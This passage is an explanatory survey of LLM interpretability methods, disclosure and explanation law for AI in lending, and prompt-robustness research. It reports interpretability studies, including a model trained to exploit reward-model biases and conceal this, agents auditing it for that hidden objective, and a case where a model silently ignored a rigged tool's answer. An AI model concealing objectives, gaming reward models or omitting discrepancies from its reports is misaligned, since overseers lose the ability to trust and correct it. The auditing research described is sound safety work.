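Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition. A common version turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = max(0, Wh + b), ĥ = Df

Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalizes having many active features. A researcher or another LLM labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Researchers evaluate the result by measuring how accurately it rebuilds the activations and testing whether turning a feature up or down changes the model's output as its label suggests.

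These tests don't show which concepts the list leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that sparse autoencoders can have unpredictable gaps. They describe earlier work in which software agents had to find the objective that a model had been trained to hide. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents used to give the model its objective, but failed with one trained on a collection that lacked them. Someone investigating an unknown problem wouldn't know which documents to include.

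An attribution graph connects features to explain one output. Researchers run the model on a prompt, record the active features and use gradients to estimate how much each contributed to the chosen token. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code-running tool that the researchers had rigged to return a wrong answer. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91, which were active when the model first read the problem, contributed more to the final answer than the features for the tool's result. This suggests that the model had worked out the sum beforehand.

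This explanation is much more detailed than a list of influential words, but it covers one answer to one prompt. It doesn't establish when or how often the model ignores its tools, and a different sum would need another graph.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained LLMs to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second reads only the description and is trained to rebuild the original activations from it. The two are trained together, with the first rewarded for descriptions that help the second rebuild the activations. Both copies first learn from text summaries written by Claude, because without this step the first copy wrote nonsense.

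The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error)/(average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. After learning from the summaries, the copies scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could develop a private code, so that a description helped with reconstruction but wasn't readable. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was evidently in the ordinary meaning of the words. In tests where the researchers knew what information the activations should contain, the descriptions became more informative with training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from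 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly constant during training. General themes were more often right than specific details, and statements that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. Anyone can check these statements by comparing the description with the text, but no comparable check exists for a statement about what the model was planning.

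The best evidence for such statements comes from intervention. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot", and used the second copy to turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations made it end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had captured something that affected the next line, but the failures and some garbled completions suggest that it captured only part of the plan.

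Each description covers one token at one layer, and its content can depend on which layer is chosen. Describing a 200-token loan assessment at a single layer would take up to 100,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also acknowledge that the method can't explain how information combines between layers or what procedure the model follows. The descriptions are a good source of hypotheses about a model, but they don't provide a global explanation of it.

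### Are neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders both add a second model that must be trained and can make its own mistakes. Researchers would not need this second model if neurons were readable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing a model's computations through its neurons.

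The Goodfire studies report that more of a model can be explained than earlier work found. Cammarata reports that in 2023 a rater gave the median neuron in a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he counted strong positive and strong negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job. They also depend on how many weak activations are included.

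Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had software agents write descriptions of the neurons. An LLM given these descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. In another test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

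These numbers are impressive, but each has limits. The 95% is for distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text. For a neuron that responds to mentions of Colorado, this is much easier than distinguishing those passages from mentions of Utah. The 2.9% is an average over tokens, so the loss could rise sharply on a few important ones. The 2.9% also leaves out the neurons in a part of the network that is active for every token. inneratom-ai calculates that counting these raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

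The Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the seemingly unrelated question of who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

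A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen for the purpose generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. So neurons contain usable information without any extra training.

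### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same kind of test to neural networks. The researchers took BERT, a language model, and replaced its parameters with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activity that matched whether each review was positive or negative. Several parts of the network passed the usual test of significance. If researchers check 100 unrelated quantities this way, about five will pass by chance.

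Correcting for the number of tests removes that problem, but others remain. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activity, and one trained to tell positive from negative reviews also did better than chance on the random network. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a trained probe can pick out words such as "wonderful". The probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network learned the concept or uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites other studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random networks, and in which methods for tracing computations produced explanations of such networks.

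Several incompatible explanations can also fit a trained network equally well. Suppose an LLM has two independent routes from a missed payment to a refusal, each sufficient on its own. One team of researchers could find the first route, show that it is sufficient, and present it as the explanation, and a second team could do the same with the other route. Switching off either route alone would not prevent the refusal, because the other would still produce it.

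The proposed remedy is to also run every method on a randomized version of the network and report how much better it does on the real one. Doing this for probes made some findings disappear and others much weaker. Other recommended comparisons include randomizing only part of the network or using a partly trained version.

This criticism affects some of the recent evidence more than the rest. Neurons in an untrained network may also respond to particular words, so a description might predict their firing fairly well. The 95% accuracy would be stronger evidence if Tigges and colleagues had a matching figure for a randomized network. They do compare against random directions in the trained model, which is useful but tests something different. The effect of removing weak activations is harder to dismiss, because an untrained network has no ability to predict text that could survive the removal.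 The edited couplet is also harder to dismiss, because an untrained network can't write one.

### From readable parts to the whole

Even with a perfect label for every neuron, a model would still be hard to explain. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged, so a 200-token response would involve about 57 million activations. Nobody could read that many labels, so someone would have to summarize them, and the summary could hide effects that cancel out.

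Even when people can read each part of a model, they may not easily find out how the parts work together. Anyone can read each branch of a decision tree, but finding the shortest explanation of one decision can take an impractical amount of computation. Similarly, the label of the neuron that adds "John" is accurate, but to predict when the model will say "John" instead of "Luke", a researcher also has to know which other neurons are active and how strongly. A list of parts is a global explanation only if it lets people predict what the model will do with new prompts.

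Two leading research groups have moved away from the goal of a complete account. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models. The equivalent team at Google DeepMind described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). These changes in priorities don't prove that a complete account is impossible, and Cammarata is more optimistic about achieving one than he used to be.

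A more achievable goal is a short explanation of one pattern of behaviour over many prompts. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the natural language descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model used it, so they looked for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They found some, and this one cause accounted for the pattern across several languages.

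They also tested this kind of explanation on a model whose hidden objective they knew. Researchers had trained it on documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, which score an LLM's responses during post-training, and then taught it to exploit 47 of those biases and conceal this. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Software agents that could read the natural language descriptions sometimes discovered that the model was exploiting known biases, even without access to its training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help them do this. But the descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found, so knowing the general rule still left them with many of its consequences to discover.

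A lender could investigate one pattern in its own model in the same way, such as the effect of religion on its recommendations. It could look for neurons that respond to religion, switch them off for all its test applications and compare the decisions with the original ones. A change would be evidence that those neurons matter, provided that switching off a random selection of equally active neurons had less effect. If nothing changed, religion might be affecting the decisions through other parts of the model. The lender would still have to compare applications that differ only in religion, and look at individual decisions as well as the average.

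## Transparency: what outsiders can see and what the law asks for

A lender needs access to a model's neurons to switch them off. Most firms that use an LLM rent it from a developer that keeps the model's parameters and training data private. The people affected may not know that a model was involved.

### Complex, withheld or undisclosed

A model can be opaque because it is too complex to follow, because its owner withholds the parameters or the training data, or because nobody tells the affected person that a model was used. Research might solve the first problem, access the second, and a notice the third, but solving one doesn't solve the others. Qwen3-8B's parameters are all available to download and inspect, but nobody can fully explain what the model does. The loan formula has only four numbers, but applicants can't use them without seeing them, and won't ask for them if they think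 a loan officer made the decision.

Secrecy and undisclosed use are much older than LLMs. FICO tells borrowers which kinds of information affect its best-known score and roughly how much, with payment history counting for about 35%, but it doesn't publish the formula. FICO uses logistic regression, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle for borrowers than complexity. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit bureau SCHUFA keep its scoring formula as a trade secret. Applicants might never find out that a lender refused them because of a credit report, so US law has required lenders to tell them since 1970.

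A simple model is hard to keep secret from anyone who can test it. Suppose an outsider could submit four invented applications to the loan formula and see the probabilities:

| Income (thousands) | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | −1.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | +1.0 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.27 | −1.0 |

The first row gives the starting value. Adding an income of 50 thousand raises the log-odds by 2.0, or 0.04 per thousand. The debt ratio of 0.4 lowers them by 1.2, so its coefficient is −3. The missed payment lowers them by 0.8. The outsider now has the whole formula. Real credit scores have more inputs, and borrowers can't invent their own records, but the principle is the same. Copying an LLM's behaviour takes far more queries and produces another network that nobody can interpret.

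### Distant suppliers and changing versions

A lender may buy its loan software from a company that rents an LLM from a developer, so the lender has no direct contract with the people who know how the model was trained. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by UK regulators in which half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Hiring an independent validator may not help, since the developer may refuse to explain a proprietary model to the validator too.

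A lender that can't see the training data can't check whether it included the lender's test files, or trace an odd recommendation to the documents behind it. The software company may also have added an instruction to every prompt, such as "be cautious about self-employed applicants", that neither the lender nor the applicant can see. That instruction could change thousands of recommendations, and studying the network wouldn't reveal it.

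The supplier can also replace the model after the lender has tested it. Suppose the share of correct assessments falls from 95% to 92%. If the lender tests the new version on another 400 files, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lender would miss the decline more often than not. Rerunning the original files would give a more precise comparison, but the lender would have to know that the model had changed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that some rules require firms to follow a set process whenever they change a model, but it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model.

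Sometimes even the lender's managers don't know that a model is in use. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks can list every AI tool their staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts. A loan officer who pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot may leave no record that a model influenced the decision.

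### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions measure what developers disclose about foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many uses. The first edition of their index, described in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored ten companies in 2023 on 100 indicators and published the reasons for each score. The indicators cover how a company builds a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it.

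The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their main models, and the index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better than the rest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that they earned about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models.

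The average had been 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. In 2024, companies that took part disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so some of the gap between companies in 2025 may reflect whether they submitted their own report. The models scored in 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are no longer current.

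The index measures disclosure, which is only one thing a lender needs. A developer could score 100 with a model that nobody understands. Publishing the sources of the training data would help a lender look for contamination, but wouldn't explain why the model recommended refusing a particular applicant.

### Which explanation, and for whom?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while local explanations matter more to customers who want to know the reasons for a decision. A supervisor may read 10,000 refusal letters, each with accurate reasons, and still not know how the model treats applicants in general, and an applicant may be unable to work out from the model's full documentation why the lender refused the loan.

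| Person asking | Question | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Validator or bank supervisor | Does the whole model work, and where does it fail? | Banking rules and guidance on model risk |
| Refused applicant in the EU | How did my data lead to this result? | Data protection law and the AI Act |
| Refused applicant in the US | What were the main reasons? | Credit law |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When a firm makes such a decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling makes it harder for lenders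 to argue that a decision isn't "solely" automated because an employee signs off on it. The same reasoning could apply to an LLM's written recommendation if staff nearly always follow it.

In February 2025, the Court decided what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. The agency couldn't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection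 authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

The ruling gives counterfactual explanations a legal use, such as telling the loan applicant that a higher income would have reversed the refusal. The word "actually" seems to require a faithful explanation as well as a clear one, and an LLM's stated reasons may not be faithful.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The user of the system, such as a lender, must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This is less demanding than explaining how the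 model computed its output. "The model recommended refusal, and a loan officer agreed because of the debt ratio" might be enough. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much an applicant could do with it while the rules that define such systems are postponed.

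### Trading explanation for safeguards

In a 2025 paper that gives their own views and not those of the BIS, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, but the rest assumed it. Banks had to document a model's theory and logic, independent validators had to judge whether it was conceptually sound, and senior managers had to understand it well enough to challenge it. A bank can meet all these requirements for the loan formula but, on a strict reading, could meet none of them for a model with billions of parameters.

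The strictest requirements also apply to the models least able to meet them, because complexity raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating brings stricter requirements, including those that depend on explanation. For models from outside suppliers, US and Japanese regulators allowed banks that lacked full information to adjust their validation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates instead held that a third-party model isn't fit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it, which, taken literally, would rule out every commercial LLM.

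The paper proposes letting firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. In return, firms would have to test often whether its outputs are stable, monitor it, strengthen human oversight and be ready to stop using it quickly. Automatic "circuit breakers" could halt it in extreme situations. Riskier uses would need better explanations, so a firm could use a less explainable model to summarize internal documents than to approve loans.

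For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests allowing complex AI only for some kinds of risk or applying a stricter output floor. The floor in the international Basel III standards stops a bank's own models from lowering its total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its required capital is based, below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives 100 billion and the bank's models give 60 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion. A floor of 85% would raise this to 85 billion, so an undetectable mistake in the model would do less damage.

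This trade-off makes most sense for a model that predicts defaults, because the bank can compare its predictions with what happened and with a simpler model's predictions. It is harder to apply to written assessments. A firm can't easily show that an LLM performs "unambiguously" better at a task with no agreed correct answer, and a human reviewer who checks an assessment's facts may still not notice that the applicant's religion affected the recommendation. *OSFI and Global Risk Institute* (2023), which the paper cites, also questions whether complex models always predict better.

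### What US regulators left out

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced the model risk guidance in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

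The guidance still covers other AI models, even ones that do the same job as an LLM. In the LendingClub study, LightGBM and the LLMs estimated the same probability for the same loans. If a large US bank used both, the guidance would cover LightGBM but not the LLMs, although people can't understand either by reading it. For covered models, the regulators accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. They also expect banks to understand and monitor vendor models, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

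The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance isn't binding on anyone. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the 2011 guidance had been applied more rigidly than regulators intended, especially at small banks.

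The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would ask "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. As of 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. The regulators do not appear to have issued it by early December.

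Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine inspections by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. Federal regulators also proposed new guidance on third-party risks that month and extended the comment period in November.

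### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued its own framework for examining banks' use of AI, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026) and signed by James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for ordinary AI, adopted after an executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

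The framework is a resource for examiners and sets no requirements or expectations for banks. It treats complexity differently from the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. Examiners may consider what happens if a system fails, how much it can do on its own and how closely people supervise it, rather than how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

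Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of many factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed. It gives more space to controls. A person can approve each output before the bank uses it, or monitor the system with the power to intervene. Banks may adapt their validation to random outputs and to models that suppliers keep updating, and may monitor rare but serious failures as well as average performance. This is close to the exchange that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed, except that there is no explainability standard from which a bank would need a waiver.

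### Does the exclusion free banks from explaining?

Some lawyers and bankers welcomed the April exclusion. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, predicts that it will remove uncertainty and help banks innovate. The American Banker piece says the 2011 guidance, written for deterministic statistical models, was a poor fit for LLMs and was slowing careful use of them. The BIS paper supports this view, since a bank can't document a model's logic if neither the bank nor the developer understands it.

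But the regulators cited novelty and rapid change as their reasons, and didn't conclude that explanations are impossible or unnecessary. Under the same footnote, banks remain responsible for choosing suitable controls for any system outside the guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks still have to deal with the risks, and American Banker expects examiners to ask how a bank tests its LLMs and who independently challenges the results. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes the regulators for leaving AI out just as banks are building it into lending. The OCC's framework has since filled part of that gap for national banks, though only as advice to examiners.

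The regulators' text fits the second reading better. The first reading is correct that the old requirements were a poor fit, but they still need a substitute, and banks now have to find one largely by themselves.

The exclusion also doesn't change a refused applicant's rights. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, points out that fair lending and credit reporting laws still apply to a generative system that decides on loans. Regulation B, which implements one of these laws, entitles US applicants to the specific main reasons for a refusal. So the US has loosened its demand for global explanations but not for local ones.

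A lender can avoid much of the difficulty by letting the loan formula make the decision and using the LLM only to write the letter. The reasons would then come from the formula's coefficients, and an employee could check the letter against them without knowing how the LLM works.

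## Robustness: small changes to the input and unfamiliar inputs

A typing error in a loan file shouldn't change the recommendation, and neither should the phrasing of the loan officer's request. A model is locally robust at an input x if every input within a set distance ε of it gets the same output:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

Global robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when the population it handles changes.

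Local robustness is easy to check for the loan formula. Suppose the applicant's recorded income and debt ratio could each be wrong by up to 10%. The most favourable corrections are an income of 55 thousand and a debt ratio of 0.36, which give log-odds of −1 + 2.2 − 1.08 − 0.8 = −0.68. The applicant would still be refused, so the decision is robust to errors of this size. The same errors could change the decision for an applicant with log-odds close to zero. A formula could avoid such borderline cases only by giving every applicant the same decision, which would make it useless.

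For global robustness, suppose the formula is right for 92% of salaried applicants and 72% of self-employed ones. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, its accuracy is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%. If their share rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 84%, although accuracy within each group hasn't changed. The lender could predict this fall from its old test, but not the effect of a recession that made the same debt ratio riskier than it used to be.

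### Altered images and hospital markers

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers mislabel photographs. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph that a classifier had labeled a panda with 58% confidence, and the classifier then labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

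Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear model gives each number a weight of 0.01, positive or negative, and every number shifts by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score. The log-odds rise by about 10.5, enough to turn a probability of 1% into one above 99%. So being linear does not protect a model with many inputs from small changes.

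Models can also fail without an attacker. In shortcut learning, a model picks up a cue that works in its training data but not elsewhere, like the orange basketballs in Lipton's example. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. About 34% of the X-rays from one source showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other, so a network could guess the diagnosis well by recognising the source. Networks could identify the source almost perfectly, perhaps with help from the metal markers that technicians place in the image. The pneumonia detector had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.82 on those from another hospital system.

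Explanations can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 of the 27 trusted it.

### What counts as a small change to a text?

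Pixels are numbers, so the distance between two images is easy to define. Text has no equally natural distance. Deleting one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change almost every word and preserve the meaning.

Researchers therefore have to define closeness by meaning, which a person or a model must judge. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an LLM paraphrase test questions and discarded versions that kept too many of the original words. An LLM judge and a second model then checked that the meaning was the same. Human annotators agreed in 92–98% of cases, so a few apparent failures in such a study may come from paraphrases that changed the question.

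"The same output" also has to mean the same meaning. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, compare the distributions of responses to two prompts, p and p′, after reducing each response to what matters, such as its recommendation. If R(p) is the distribution of recommendations for p, the model is consistent when

distance(R(p), R(p′)) ≤ ε whenever p and p′ ask for the same thing

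They also require the distance to exceed ε when the prompts ask for different things, which rules out the model that refuses everyone.

### Two versions of one loan request

Suppose one loan officer writes "Assess this application" and another writes "Should we lend to this person?", each followed by the same three facts. The model recommends a smaller loan both times, but calls the missed payment "minor" in one assessment and "isolated" in the other. The assessments differ only in wording, so the model has not failed.

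Suppose a model recommends refusing a request but recommends approving the same request when it is phrased differently. That would be a robustness failure if the phrasing caused the difference, but the difference may be chance. If the model recommends refusal 55% of the time and approval 45% of the time for both phrasings, single runs of each will disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time.

Such noise is common. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly judged which of two answers was better. With nothing changed between runs, their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average. The rate varied widely by question, from zero on about three in ten questions to 56% on one.

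If the true refusal rates are 55% and 35%, as in the earlier test of deleting the missed payment, 200 runs of each request are enough to distinguish the effect of phrasing from chance. A difference that large could mean a refusal for one more applicant in every five, yet phrasing accounts for little of the variance between runs. The overall refusal rate is 45%, which gives a variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Each request's rate differs from that average by 0.10, so phrasing contributes 0.10² = 0.01, or about 4% of the variance, and chance accounts for the other 96%.

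Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the model then always picks the most likely word. If the probability of "refuse" is 0.51 for one phrasing of a request and 0.49 for another, the recommendations will be opposite, even though the phrasing barely changed the probabilities. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 wouldn't change the recommendation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also cites evidence that differences in computing infrastructure can make accuracy vary between runs even at temperature zero.

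### Format effects and scoring errors

In the best-known early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt fixed and varied only its format, such as capital letters, spacing and the symbols between fields. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Comparisons between models were also unreliable. When one size of Llama 2 beat another by at least two points, a different format put the other ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

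Part of this sensitivity may have come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The usual automatic method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, and Sclar and colleagues used a similar one. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judged whether the model's written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. A careful rule-based scorer for mathematics gave similarly steady results, so the improvement didn't depend on using an LLM judge.

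But the same study also found evidence of real instability. Human annotators checked answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and the answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 73% of the questions. On the hardest science benchmark, the figure was 52%. Better scoring removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but many individual answers still depended on the template.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

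Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all versions.

That figure includes changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which the researchers counted as different results. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, but it was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by majority vote. Even if those two groups of questions didn't overlap, mismatches involving a correct answer could make up at most 15.9% of all questions. So more than a quarter of the mismatches were between a wrong answer and declining to answer, which matters less than losing a correct one.

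Large effects on single questions can also cancel out in the average. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each with every version of the prompt. Starting with "Please" instead of "I order you to" raised accuracy on one question by 61 percentage points and lowered it on another by 63, but made no significant difference overall. A lender that tested only average accuracy would conclude that politeness doesn't matter, and could miss a large effect on an individual file.

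Chance alone can change an LLM's individual answers while leaving the overall distribution almost the same. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers had an LLM recommend a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated the exercise. The parties' overall shares were practically identical, but 15% of respondents got a different recommendation the second time.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

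In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models from 2025 and open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed the questions in ways that should leave the correct answer the same. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across the benchmarks, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
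|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

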